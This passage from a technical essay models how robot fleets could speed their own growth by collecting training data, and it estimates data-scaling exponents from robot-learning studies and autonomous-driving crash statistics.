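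| Testing | 120 trials, or 4–6 robot-hours for phone packing, without resets | Calculated from *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
| Installing the new model | Seconds to tens of seconds | *SOP* |
| Building robots and plant | Years for millions of humanoids | Forethought |

These runs all start from a pretrained model, so a company that has to train one from scratch needs longer. Even so, the software steps take hours, while the physical step takes years. Because the full loop includes production, manufacturing largely determines the loop's generation time.

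Faster retraining also brings little if the data stock is already large. After a fleet has recorded at a constant rate for a year, one more day adds 0.27% to its data. With β at 0.26, as in Figure's parcel tests, retraining with that day's recordings raises capability by about 0.07%.

Retraining can help more when the new recordings capture the current model's mistakes. In *SOP*'s shelf-restocking test, 80 extra hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of robot practice with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. A short cycle of practice, correction and retraining can therefore improve a fleet quickly, but the flow of data still can't grow until the fleet does.

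The software steps probably also have a minimum duration. A robot cannot record whether it packed a phone correctly until it has finished packing it. Updating the model too often may also reduce performance. With 16 robots packing phones, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports success rates of 75.0% when the robots received a new model every 100 training steps, 86.7% at every 500 steps and 80.0% at every 1,500. Each result comes from 120 trials, so the difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be chance, but the drop at 100 is less likely to be. With very frequent updates, the robots may gather too little experience with each version.

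Larger fleets can create delays. In the 96-robot run, a fault interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted robots individually and lost only 1.3% of robot time. If every fault stopped the whole fleet, doubling the fleet would roughly double the share of time lost, because faults would come twice as often and each would still stop every robot.

Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely for AI research. In Ord's account, if each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth accelerates while generations get shorter, then settles into a faster exponential once they reach the minimum. A robot company could follow the same path. If its fleet doubled every generation, and generations took 24 months, then 18, then 12 from then on, its growth would accelerate for three and a half years and then stay at 100% a year.

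### Ceilings on capability

Capability itself may have a limit. The possible limits Ord lists for AI systems include hardware, algorithms, and training data that lacks information about some skills. Similarly, a parcel-sorting robot's arm has a top speed, and recordings of parcel sorting contain little information about folding clothes.

Suppose A can never exceed a maximum value Aₘₐₓ. Without crowding, the fleet's growth rate rises toward s·Aₘₐₓᵞ, so growth approaches a steady exponential. If capability can rise fourfold and γ is 1, a fleet that now doubles every year ends up doubling every three months. With crowding, the growth rate falls once capability nears its maximum, because the fleet keeps getting larger and capability can no longer rise enough to compensate. With θ at 0.5, the fleet eventually grows with the square of time.

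The distance to the ceiling depends on how A is measured. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, fleet training raised average success across five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3%. If A is the success rate, reaching 100% would raise A by only 2.8%. Even with γ at 2, that would raise the fleet's growth rate by less than 6%, for example from 50% a year to about 53%.

A has no ceiling if it is defined as the number of tasks per failure. On phone packing, that number rose from about 5 to 60 with 96 robots, and it would be infinite for a robot that never failed. Ord shows that some quantities can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. His example is a similar measure, the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the success rate reaches 100%. He doubts that such a measure would make a feedback loop run ever faster, because it describes how long a system works without a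 mistake, not how quickly it works. Robot orders should also stay finite even if A became infinite.

### Whether an impossible date is informative

A model that predicts an infinite fleet can still be useful, even though no real fleet can be infinite. Ord treats the date of the predicted infinity only as a sign of where the model must fail, and argues that exponential growth is also a useful model even though it fits only until it meets some limit. A hyperbola may fit for only a short time, but the quantity can grow by several orders of magnitude in that time.

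Human population provides a historical test. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to population data that reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Time magazine presented the result as a prediction of human extinction. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slow exponential growth at first, then gradual acceleration, and from about 1700 a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030.

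Both dates are useless as forecasts of population, but the curve matched population growth fairly well for a long time. A simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 implies growth of 0.3% a year in 1700 and 1.7% in 1970. Population would then increase 5.5-fold between those years, close to the actual increase of about sixfold. Exponential growth at the 1700 rate would give only a 2.3-fold increase.

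The objection still has some force, because nothing in the hyperbola indicated when it would fail. Population growth stopped accelerating around 1970, but the change was slow to show in the total. Umpleby's website, which collects work on the 1960 forecast, lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The number of robots in service could likewise stay close to an accelerating curve for years after its growth rate peaked, so the growth rate is the better early warning.

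## How capability rises with robot data

The data-returns exponent β has a large effect on how soon the loop speeds up, but the only measured values used so far come from one company's parcel tests. To measure β, engineers train the same model on two amounts of data, D₁ and D₂, and test both versions on the same tasks. Then

β = log(A₂/A₁) / log(D₂/D₁)

If doubling the data makes a robot 10% more productive, the exponent β is about 0.14. The robot, the network and the test have to stay the same, or the result will include the effect of other improvements. With more than two amounts of data, researchers usually plot the logarithm of productivity against the logarithm of data and fit a straight line, whose slope is β.

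Most robot experiments measure how fast errors fall with more data, rather than how fast capability rises. Researchers fit the curve F = cD⁻ᵏ, where F is the failure rate, D is the amount of data, and k is the exponent. Converting k to β requires a definition of capability.

### Success rate or time between failures

Suppose a robot fails at 20% of its tasks and k is 0.3. Ten times the data multiplies the failure rate by 10⁻⁰·³, which is about one half. The table continues through four tenfold increases, and each β applies to the most recent increase.

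| Data | Failure rate | Success rate | β from success rate | Tasks per failure | β from tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | – | 5 | – |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 0.051 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 0.023 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 0.011 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.006 | 79 | 0.3 |

The success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its gains shrink toward zero. Its elasticity is k times the failure rate divided by the success rate. The number of tasks per failure grows as D⁰·³ without limit, and so does the mean time between failures if each task takes the same time. The two measures have the same elasticity at a success rate of 50%, so the choice between them matters mainly for reliable robots.

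A growth model should use the quantity that determines how fast each robot adds new robots. For a robot whose work covers its costs, this is roughly the value of that work relative to the robot's running cost. Using tasks per failure instead assumes that productivity is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a robot that fails half as often is worth twice as much.

That would be correct if the only cost were paying a person to fix failures, because halving the failures would let the same person look after twice as many robots. But the hardware costs money whether or not the robot fails. Suppose a robot costs $3 an hour in hardware and $3 an hour in human help. With k at 0.3, ten times the data cuts the total from $6 to about $4.50, so the robot does 33% more work per dollar and β is 0.12. The next tenfold increase gives a β of 0.08, and β keeps falling because the hardware still costs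 $3.

Changing the scale of A does not change the loop exponent b, as long as γ uses the same scale. If A is tasks per failure, β stays at 0.3, but γ falls as failures become rare, because removing them saves less and less money. If A is work per dollar, β itself falls. It would be a mistake to combine a β of 0.3 measured on failures with a γ that describes how sales respond to work per dollar, because their product would stay constant while the real loop weakened.

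### A million demonstrations on real robots

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent to the performance of real robots. They used AgiBot World, a dataset of over a million demonstrations in which people steered one type of two-armed robot through 217 everyday tasks. They pretrained a model on 100,000, 250,000 or a million demonstrations, or skipped pretraining, then fine-tuned each version on four test tasks, including folding shorts and pouring water. Each version attempted each task 30 times and received partial credit for partly finished work.

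The average score was 0.28 without pretraining, then 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58 as the data grew. Shi and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between these scores and a perfect score of 1, and found an exponent of 0.08. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 5,800 times as much data.

The fit has only four points. For the version without pretraining, it uses the number of fine-tuning demonstrations, because zero has no logarithm. Between 100,000 and a million demonstrations, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.42, which gives a slightly higher exponent of 0.10. If A is the score itself, β over the same range is 0.09. The choice of measure matters little here because the scores are near 0.5.

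Demonstrations of the test task were far more valuable. With 15 to 120 of them, the gap shrank with an exponent of 0.67 for wiping a table and 0.36 for making a sandwich. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings to remove differences in the human operators' speed, the exponent rose to 1.01 for wiping but only to 0.38 for making a sandwich.

These high exponents describe the start of a learning curve, when the robot has seen the task only a few times, so they are weak evidence of what happens after a million demonstrations. An exponent also depends on more than the task, since a change in data processing raised one of them by half. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found power laws in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy recorded behaviour, but their coefficients also depended heavily on the task, the network design and the way the model encodes its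 inputs.

### Why new places and objects count for more than repetition

The amount of data is often less important than what it contains. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early systematic study of this from 2024. In it, Lin and colleagues found that a robot's performance with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places followed a power law in the number of different objects and places in its training data. Adding variety helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same setting.

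Shi and colleagues tested the effect of variety with three samples, each a tenth of AgiBot World. The average score was 0.33 with a sample from a few scenes, 0.36 with a sample from the tasks most relevant to the tests, and 0.46 with a sample containing a tenth of the recordings of every task. The third sample gave better results than the second even though fewer of its recordings (59% against 71%) involved the skills that the tests required. The difference of 0.10 between them is almost as large as the 0.11 gained by increasing pretraining data from 100,000 to a million demonstrations.

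Variety of scenes also mattered more than variety of tasks when the testers used new objects and environments. The varied sample led the few-scenes sample by 0.13 and the few-tasks sample by 0.08.

An invented example shows why repeated recordings in the same places help so little. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time because it moves clumsily and another 30% because its surroundings are unfamiliar. The first failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, and the second to the square root of the number of places. If engineers collect four times as many recordings in the same places, total failures fall from 40% to 35%. If they spread those recordings over four times as many places, failures fall to 20%. An engineer who measured k would get 0.10 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

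A fleet's β therefore depends on where its robots work. Ten thousand robots in similar sorting centres could produce a large data stock with a low β, even before accounting for duplicate recordings.

Variety in robot type seems to matter less. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained only on data from AgiBot's robot with one pretrained on a mixture from 22 kinds of robot. They then fine-tuned both, in simulation, for an arm that was in the mixture but not in AgiBot's data. The mixture model did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were level with 250, and the single-robot model did better with more. This suggests that a company's recordings can keep some of their value when it switches to a new robot design, which would lower the rate of data decay, μ.

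### Why precision can take far more data

Variety helps a robot cope with places it has not seen, but some jobs happen in the same place every day and require great accuracy. Xu and colleagues simulated such jobs, using a robot arm that inserted a peg into a hole, stacked narrow blocks, or rolled a ball into a target area. They trained over 100 models, varying the tolerance of each task and the number of demonstrations. Software, rather than people, produced the demonstrations.

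The failure rate followed a power law at every tolerance, but the exponent k was much lower for tight ones. With 10 mm of clearance around the peg, k was 0.72, so 2.6 times as many demonstrations would halve the failures. With 4 mm, k was 0.19, and halving the failures would take 38 times as many demonstrations. For the hardest stacking task, k was 0.06, and halving the failures would take about 100,000 times as many.

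They then fitted a second equation for the number of demonstrations, N, that the robot needs to reach a given success rate:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

P is the tolerance, m and n are constants, and c is the tightest tolerance the system could ever achieve. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. The fitted values imply that 90% success takes about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm, 300,000 at 5 mm and nearly 30 million at 4 mm. The two larger numbers are extrapolations, since Xu and colleagues give example dataset sizes of 200 to 2,000. The calculation assumes base-2 logarithms, which make the fitted values of the two equations agree.

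This limit exists because more data cannot correct every source of error. If the camera does not show the gap between peg and hole clearly, another thousand recordings from the same camera will not reveal it. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm.

Ambiguous demonstrations have a similar effect. The software that produced the main dataset corrected its alignment twice before inserting the peg, so similar images were followed by different movements. This made the correct movement harder for the model to learn. A second version of the software inserted the peg directly. It succeeded only about half the time at 5 mm, compared with 98% for the first version, but the researchers kept only its successes. Training on these lowered c to 1.27 mm.

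The variety that prepares a robot for new workplaces may also make precise work harder to learn, at least with the same cameras and network. When only the positions of the objects varied, c was 1.00 mm, but it rose to 2.35 mm when their sizes and orientations varied too. If a fleet started with easy jobs and moved on to tighter tolerances, its β would fall, even if learning followed a power law within each job.

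The exact exponents are less certain than the pattern. Each point comes from one training run, and the researchers averaged the three best test results from that run, which tends to overstate the model's performance. The ball-rolling task also showed no clear power law until they used a larger network, so how much more data helps depends partly on computing power. They have not yet repeated the tests on a physical robot.

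### Prediction error and the largest datasets

Testing a robot thousands of times is slow, so many developers measure prediction error instead. This is the difference between the movement a model predicts and the movement in a recording it was not trained on.

The Astribot team's *Mind to Hand* (2025) uses this measure to study what happens when a model trains on the same recordings repeatedly. The robot, a two-armed machine that Astribot makes, picks up objects and puts them into containers. The team used a formula from language-model research:

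L = B/D′ʲ + E, where D′ = U + U·n*·(1 − e⁻ⁿᐟⁿ*)

L is the prediction error, B is a constant, j is the exponent, and E is an error that no amount of data removes. U is the amount of unique data and n is the number of extra passes over it. The constant n* determines how quickly extra passes lose their value. If n* were 5, five extra passes over 1,000 hours of recordings would make them worth about 4,160 hours of new recordings, and no number of passes could make them worth more than 6,000.

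The formula's predictions closely matched the measured errors, but the paper does not give a value for j. The experiment also varied the number of passes over one dataset, not the number of recordings. It supports the general shape of the curve, including the floor E. Near that floor, each extra percent of data reduces error by a smaller and smaller percentage, so a power law fitted at an earlier stage would overestimate later improvement.

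*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), from the robot software company Generalist AI, describes a much larger dataset, with 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces and more than 10,000 hours added each week. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data and then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error fell on all 16 as the pretraining data grew. Generalist reports that the error followed a power law but does not give the exponent in the text. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots, although the largest gains came from combining it with hundreds of hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

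Xu and colleagues found that prediction error did not reliably track whether the robot finished its task, so even a published exponent for prediction error would not be β. A small average error may include one large mistake when the robot has to grip something.

The next model, GEN-1, shows how hard it is to estimate β from successive products. Generalist AI announced it in April 2026, with over 500,000 hours of recordings, and reported that average success rose from 64% to 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The amount of data less than doubled, so if the extra data alone cut the failure rate from 36% to 1%, k would be about 5.8. No controlled experiment here comes close to that value. The company also changed its pretraining, let the model learn from its own attempts, and improved how the model runs on the robot, and these changes probably account for most of the gain.

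GEN-1's base model learned from people wearing low-cost recording devices and used no robot data. Adapting it to each task took about an hour of robot data. As with Xiaomi's handheld grippers, almost none of the data came from a fleet. Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist, reports that a later model, GEN-1.5, was still improving smoothly after eight months of pretraining. This suggests that more pretraining still brings gains, but it does not show how large they are.

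### Demonstrations and robots at work

Most of these studies used curated demonstrations. Skilled operators recorded AgiBot World and checkers verified the results, while Xu and colleagues discarded every failed attempt. These experiments therefore measure how much capability improves with curated recordings, not with data from robots at work, which the feedback loop depends on.

The return to working data could be lower, because a robot that sorts parcels all day mostly sees familiar situations. It could also be higher, because recordings of the current model's mistakes can be especially useful, as in *SOP*'s shelf-restocking test. The phone-packing test in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is one of the few measurements that use data from the robots' own attempts. The improvement from 16 robots to 96 gives k of about 1.15, while β is 0.07 if A is the success rate. But the larger fleet had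 two failures in 120 trials, so a few more or fewer would change k considerably. The robots were also practising one task in a controlled experiment rather than serving customers.

In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) propose a law for robots that keep learning after deployment. In their system, the model's weights stay fixed while an AI agent builds up a library of skills and a record of past mistakes. They expect errors on related future tasks to fall toward a floor as a power of the robot's reusable experience. An episode counts toward this experience only to the extent that the robot can retrieve it and apply it in a new scene, so two robots with the same number of recordings could have very different amounts of reusable experience.

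Nie and colleagues present this law as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean holding the models and tools fixed, letting the robot gain experience, and measuring its errors on new tasks at each stage. They also expect the robot to need less teaching for each new task. A β measured on a fixed set of tasks would miss that benefit, so it may understate the return to data for a company whose robots keep taking on new work.

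### A defensible range for β

The table lists the available exponents. An asterisk marks a value calculated here from reported results. For failures, gaps and prediction errors, the exponent is the rate of decrease.

| Study | Data | Measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, pretraining | Real robots, up to 1 million demonstrations | Gap to perfect score | 0.08 |
| Same tests | 100,000 to 1 million demonstrations | Average score | 0.09* |
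| Same study, fine-tuning | 15 to 120 demonstrations | Gap to perfect score | 0.36 to 1.01 |
| Xu and colleagues, peg | Simulation, 4 to 10 mm clearance | Failure rate | 0.19 to 0.72 |
| Same study, stacking | Simulation, 4 to 10 mm tolerance | Failure rate | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Same study, ball | Simulation, 35 to 200 mm target radius | Failure rate | 0.07 to 0.50 |
| *Mind to Hand* | Repeated passes over one dataset | Prediction error | Not stated |
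| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Up to 270,000 hours | Prediction error | Not stated |
| Figure, parcels | 10 to 60 hours of demonstrations | Parcels per hour | 0.26* |
| Same tests | 10 to 60 hours of demonstrations | Correct barcodes; parcels per failure | 0.04*; 0.42* |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phones | 16 to 96 robots, equal time each | Success rate; failure rate | 0.07*; 1.15* |

The highest exponents come from small datasets on single, fairly forgiving tasks. They are useful for predicting how quickly a robot will learn a new job, but a growth model has to cover many tenfold increases in data. The pretraining result, a β of about 0.1, is more relevant to such a model because it covers several tasks and a large dataset.

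If A means useful output per robot, a range of 0.05 to 0.3 is defensible, with 0.1 as a reasonable central value. The lower end allows for robots that already succeed most of the time, and the upper end is slightly above Figure's result for speed. If A means tasks per failure, 0.1 to 0.5 is more suitable, but only if γ is measured on the same scale. Both ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals, and values for robots at work could fall outside them.

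With γ at 1 and the other inputs as in the earlier table of blow-up times, the blow-up is about 30 years away at the lower end of the first range and 6 years away at the upper end. Both estimates assume that β stays constant. On a fixed set of jobs, β would fall as the robots approached perfect performance, so keeping it constant for decades requires assuming that the fleet keeps moving into work it has not yet mastered.

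## Redundant data and rare events in large fleets

Robots that work at the same time often record similar things, which lowers the redundancy exponent φ. Each robot also meets fewer new situations as the data stock grows. If engineers measured β on raw recordings, β already includes this second effect, so a growth model should not count it again in φ.

### Measuring the two effects separately

Ten robots working for 100 days produce as many hours of recordings as 100 robots working for ten days. If models trained on the two sets perform equally well, φ is 1. If φ is 0.7, the larger fleet's recordings are worth half as much, perhaps because all 100 robots handled the same week's products. If β is 0.1, the model trained on the larger fleet's recordings would then be about 7% less capable.

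Experiments that give every robot the same amount of time and vary the number of robots measure the combined effect of φ and β. *Learning from Fleet Experience* compared 16 and 96 robots in this way. Its exponents already include any duplication between the robots, so multiplying them by a φ below 1 would count that duplication twice.

Repetition over time can lead to the same mistake. Suppose capability rises by 0.15% when the number of different situations in the data rises by 1%, and that number rises by 0.67% when the hours rise by 1%. Then β measured on hours is 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.1. An analyst who multiplied it by 0.67 again would get 0.067. With φ and γ at 1, no crowding and a one-year doubling time, this error would push the predicted blow-up from 16 years away to 23.

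### How many independent robots a fleet is worth

Suppose engineers use a fleet's recordings to estimate how often a suction cup slips on a certain kind of parcel. Each robot's result has variance σ², and the results of any two robots have correlation ρ. The average over N robots then has variance

σ²·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

With M independent robots, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective fleet size:

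M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The table uses a correlation of only 0.01. Its last column gives the percentage rise in M from one percent more robots.

| Robots | Effective fleet size | φ at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 |

No fleet can provide more information than 1/ρ independent robots, which is 100 here. The formula is exact for estimating an average but only a rough guide to training data, because a control model learns many things at once and each has its own correlation.

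φ is constant in the growth model, but here it falls toward zero as the fleet grows. With b at 0.3 and θ at 0.05, runaway growth requires φ above 0.17, and in a fleet with this correlation, φ drops below that at about 500 robots. Without crowding, the growth rate keeps rising but never blows up, because useful data arrives no faster than 100 independent robots could record it. At b = 0.3, the growth rate doubles each time the data stock grows tenfold. If one tenfold increase finishes in year 10, the next finishes in year 100.

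### New sites and tasks

Robots in the same building share its lighting, layout and products, so moving some of them elsewhere makes their recordings less alike. Suppose the correlation is 0.01 between robots at the same site and 0.001 between robots at different sites. A thousand robots at one site are then equivalent to 91 independent robots. The same thousand are equivalent to about 350 if they are spread evenly over ten sites, and about 480 over 100 sites. A fleet that keeps growing by opening sites can approach but not exceed the equivalent of 1,000 independent robots. To go further, it needs more varied work, such as folding clothes as well as sorting parcels.

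If different sites have nothing in common, there is no overall limit. Once each site has many robots, φ depends on how quickly the company adds sites. A company that increases its number of sites by 60% each time its fleet doubles has a φ of about 0.68. A company can therefore roughly estimate φ from its records of robots and sites, without training any models.

### Why new situations become rarer

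Even a single robot meets the same situations repeatedly. Suppose these situations follow a Zipf law, in which the probability of the i-th most common situation is proportional to i⁻ᵃ, with a above 1. Word frequencies in text are an example of such a law.

After n recordings, the robot has probably met every situation with a probability above 1/n. These are roughly the n¹ᐟᵃ most common ones. Adding up the probabilities of all the others gives the chance that the next situation is new, which is proportional to

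n^(−(1 − 1/a))

At a = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a tenfold increase in hours cuts the chance of something new by a factor of about 2.2 and raises the number of different situations in the data stock about 4.6-fold.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) turns this into a model of learning. An algorithm memorises the correct answer for every item it has seen and fails only on new items, so its error rate is the chance that the next item is new. Hutter writes the Zipf exponent a as α + 1 and finds that errors fall as n^(−α/(1 + α)), which is the same formula. A failure exponent of 0.08, as in the AgiBot pretraining tests, would correspond to a ≈ 1.09, which means an extremely long list of rare situations.

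In Hutter's model, errors fall much faster if the list of items is short. The error rate falls exponentially if the number of items is fixed and all are equally common. A robot that handles the same few hundred products might learn this way, and would then have little left to learn at that site.

Real models can also handle situations that only resemble ones they have seen, so the Zipf exponent may not determine their learning rate. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data built from layers of simpler parts. It finds that learning to sort items into classes follows Hutter's exponent after a long initial phase, but that the Zipf law does not change the long-run exponent for predicting the next item in a sequence. Many robot control models predict the next movement, so the result for sequences may apply better to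 them.

### A robot that ran out of new books

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that improved its own model through useful work. For two weeks, the robot, an arm on a wheeled base, photographed shelves in an East Asian library. A vision model identified the books, and software checked its answers against the library's catalogue. This check left 5,019 of the 8,232 images for retraining.

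The share of test images that the model read correctly rose from 32.4% to 71.8%. Most of the gain came from the first 1.5 hours of recordings, about 1,350 images, and then progress levelled off. There was only one robot, so duplication between robots cannot explain the plateau. Part of the repetition came from the scanning method. The robot moved only half the width of a photograph between stops, so it photographed most books at least twice.

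The test set had only 71 images, so it could have missed further gains of several percentage points beyond the plateau. Training on the library images also raised the model's accuracy on difficult text from other sources, from 24.8% to 46.6% for English and from 30.8% to 38.0% for Chinese. These gains levelled off at about the same point. Grannen and colleagues recommend sending robots to messy places that internet data covers poorly, with tasks hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough that people don't have to label everything.

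### Repetition in Waymo's training data

Driving offers much larger datasets. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, on up to 447,000 hours of driving. The models predict how the car and other road users will move over the next 11 seconds. In simulated traffic, failures became less common as the researchers increased computing power. A failure meant a collision, or much more or less progress than a human driver made. The researchers increased model size and the amount of data together, so an exponent for data alone cannot be taken from these results.

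The recordings contain only manual driving by safety drivers. The researchers removed duplicates before training, but a lot of repetition remained. Each training example covers 16 seconds, and a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples share about 90% of their content. The 541 million examples total 2.4 million hours, more than five times the actual driving time.

The models' prediction error levelled off. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this was due to the limited dataset, the overlap between examples, and the simplified scene description the models receive. They also note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the data. This may help explain why, for a given computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs relatively more data.

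### Miles driven and crashes

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. The table combines an early result from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* with Waymo's reports at 170 million, 220 million and 270 million miles, the last covering driving through June 2026.

| Miles without a driver | Reduction in serious-injury crashes | Reduction in all injury crashes |
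|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% | – |
| 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| 270 million | 95% | 82% |

The rate of serious crashes fell from 15% to 5% of the human rate while mileage rose almost fivefold. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.7. The rate of all injury crashes did not change between 170 and 270 million miles, which gives an exponent of zero.

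Neither number measures β. Each report covers all miles since the start, so recent improvements appear slowly. The crash counts also include crashes that other drivers caused, which better software cannot always prevent. Serious crashes are so rare that small differences matter. If the human crash rate stayed the same, the fall from 8% to 6% between the second and third reports would imply no serious crashes in the 50 million miles between them. Rounding or a changed comparison group could easily explain that. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

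Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Tesla's customers have driven far more miles, but with a person supervising. Carscoops reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. The fleet had covered just over 7 billion miles then and had passed 10 billion by early May, according to Tesla North (2026), but customers still had to supervise the software.

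Electrek doubts that any particular mileage unlocks autonomy, because not all data is equally useful. The Zipf calculation supports this doubt. At a = 1.5, going from 7 to 10 billion miles lowers the chance of encountering a new situation by only 11%, and there is no threshold at 10 billion.

Data from a small fleet can also prove little about rare failures, as Tesla's robotaxis show. They had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, mostly with safety monitors on board, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*. Waymo had one every 98,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. With only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla's rate runs from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, which includes Waymo's rate.

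In July 2026, Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If incidents are independent and happen once every m miles on average, the chance of driving n miles without one is e⁻ⁿᐟᵐ, which is about 5% when n is three times m. With 95% confidence, 380,000 miles without an incident therefore rules out only rates above one every 127,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a major collision every 699,000 miles. Showing that the robotaxis do at least as well would take about 2.1 million miles without a major collision. They had driven just over a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

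Crash rates can also rise because a fleet takes on harder work. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the city share of miles driven with Tesla's software rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City driving is more complex, so this shift would raise the average crash rate even if the software improved on every type of road. The shift cannot explain the 160% rise in highway crashes with airbag deployment, which Motorhead attributes to worsening safety as well as more driving.

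### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to find. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that ordinary recordings can obscure the information in dangerous ones. Each training step adjusts the model using an average over a batch of recordings. Suppose a fraction p of the recordings involve danger and the rest add only noise to the average. Liu and Feng prove that leaving out the ordinary recordings does not bias the average and reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/p, which is a million if one recording in a million is dangerous.

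The proof assumes that dangerous and ordinary recordings require adjustments of similar size, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. The method works only for learning about danger, since a car still needs ordinary recordings to learn ordinary driving.

As a car gets safer, it meets fewer dangerous events to learn from, and the same could happen to a robot fleet. Suppose D counts only recorded failures, and the failure rate falls as D⁻ᵏ. Useful data then arrives at the rate RᵠD⁻ᵏ, and the growth model's condition for runaway growth changes from φb > θ to φb > (1 + k)θ. If k is 0.3, the feedback loop's strength, φb, has to be 30% greater to overcome the same crowding, θ.

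### Where large fleets have the greatest advantage

A large fleet collects little more useful data about everyday work than a small one, but it encounters rare problems much sooner. The table gives the chance that at least one robot encounters a particular problem on a given day, assuming robots encounter it independently.

| Frequency per robot | 1,000 robots | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 days | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
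| Once in 10,000 days | 10% | 63% |
| Once in a million days | 0.1% | 1% |

The extra 9,000 robots add almost nothing for the most common problem, but they make an encounter with the rarest nearly ten times as likely, so φ for the rarest is close to 1. Amazon's Robin fleet handles 6 million packages a day, so it encounters a one-in-a-million problem about six times a day. A pilot project that handles 10,000 packages a day would encounter it about once every 100 days.

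Liu and Feng (2022), in an earlier version of their paper, put the fatal crash rate for human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so at the human rate it would encounter one fatal crash about every six months. A fleet a hundred times smaller would take about 50 years to encounter one.

This advantage is smaller when rare problems have a common cause. A snowstorm, a power cut or a faulty software update can affect thousands of robots on the same day, and their recordings of it may be nearly identical. The fleet would then have many recordings of one rare event but still few of the others.

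### Choosing which recordings to keep

A company can raise φ without opening new sites if its robots upload unusual events and discard most routine recordings. Suppose ordinary recordings follow the earlier formula with ρ = 0.01, and each robot also adds a small amount of rare, unduplicated material. The table gives the value of that material relative to one robot's ordinary recordings.

| Value of rare material per robot | φ with 1,000 robots | φ with 10,000 robots |
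|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

If better selection and heavier weighting in training raise the value of rare material from 0.01 to 0.1, φ roughly triples for the smaller fleet. In this example φ also rises with fleet size, because ordinary recordings stop adding anything while rare ones keep accumulating. The values are invented, and no one appears to have measured φ on a commercial robot fleet.

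A company has to recognise rare events before it can select them. Liu and Feng describe Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did and flags differences, but they found no published details. A robot could similarly flag dropped objects or moments when a person took over. The earlier version of Liu and Feng's paper explains that recordings of crashes are not enough, because a model also needs near misses to learn which actions avoid a crash.

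Automatic filters can remove useful recordings. In the library project, software discarded images when the model's answers did not match the catalogue. This kept mistakes out of the training data, but it probably also removed some of the hardest images.

Once a dataset contains recordings of rare events, giving them more weight in training can help. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which giving rare scenarios a larger share of the training data significantly improved performance. However, a model trained on too many emergencies may brake for no reason.

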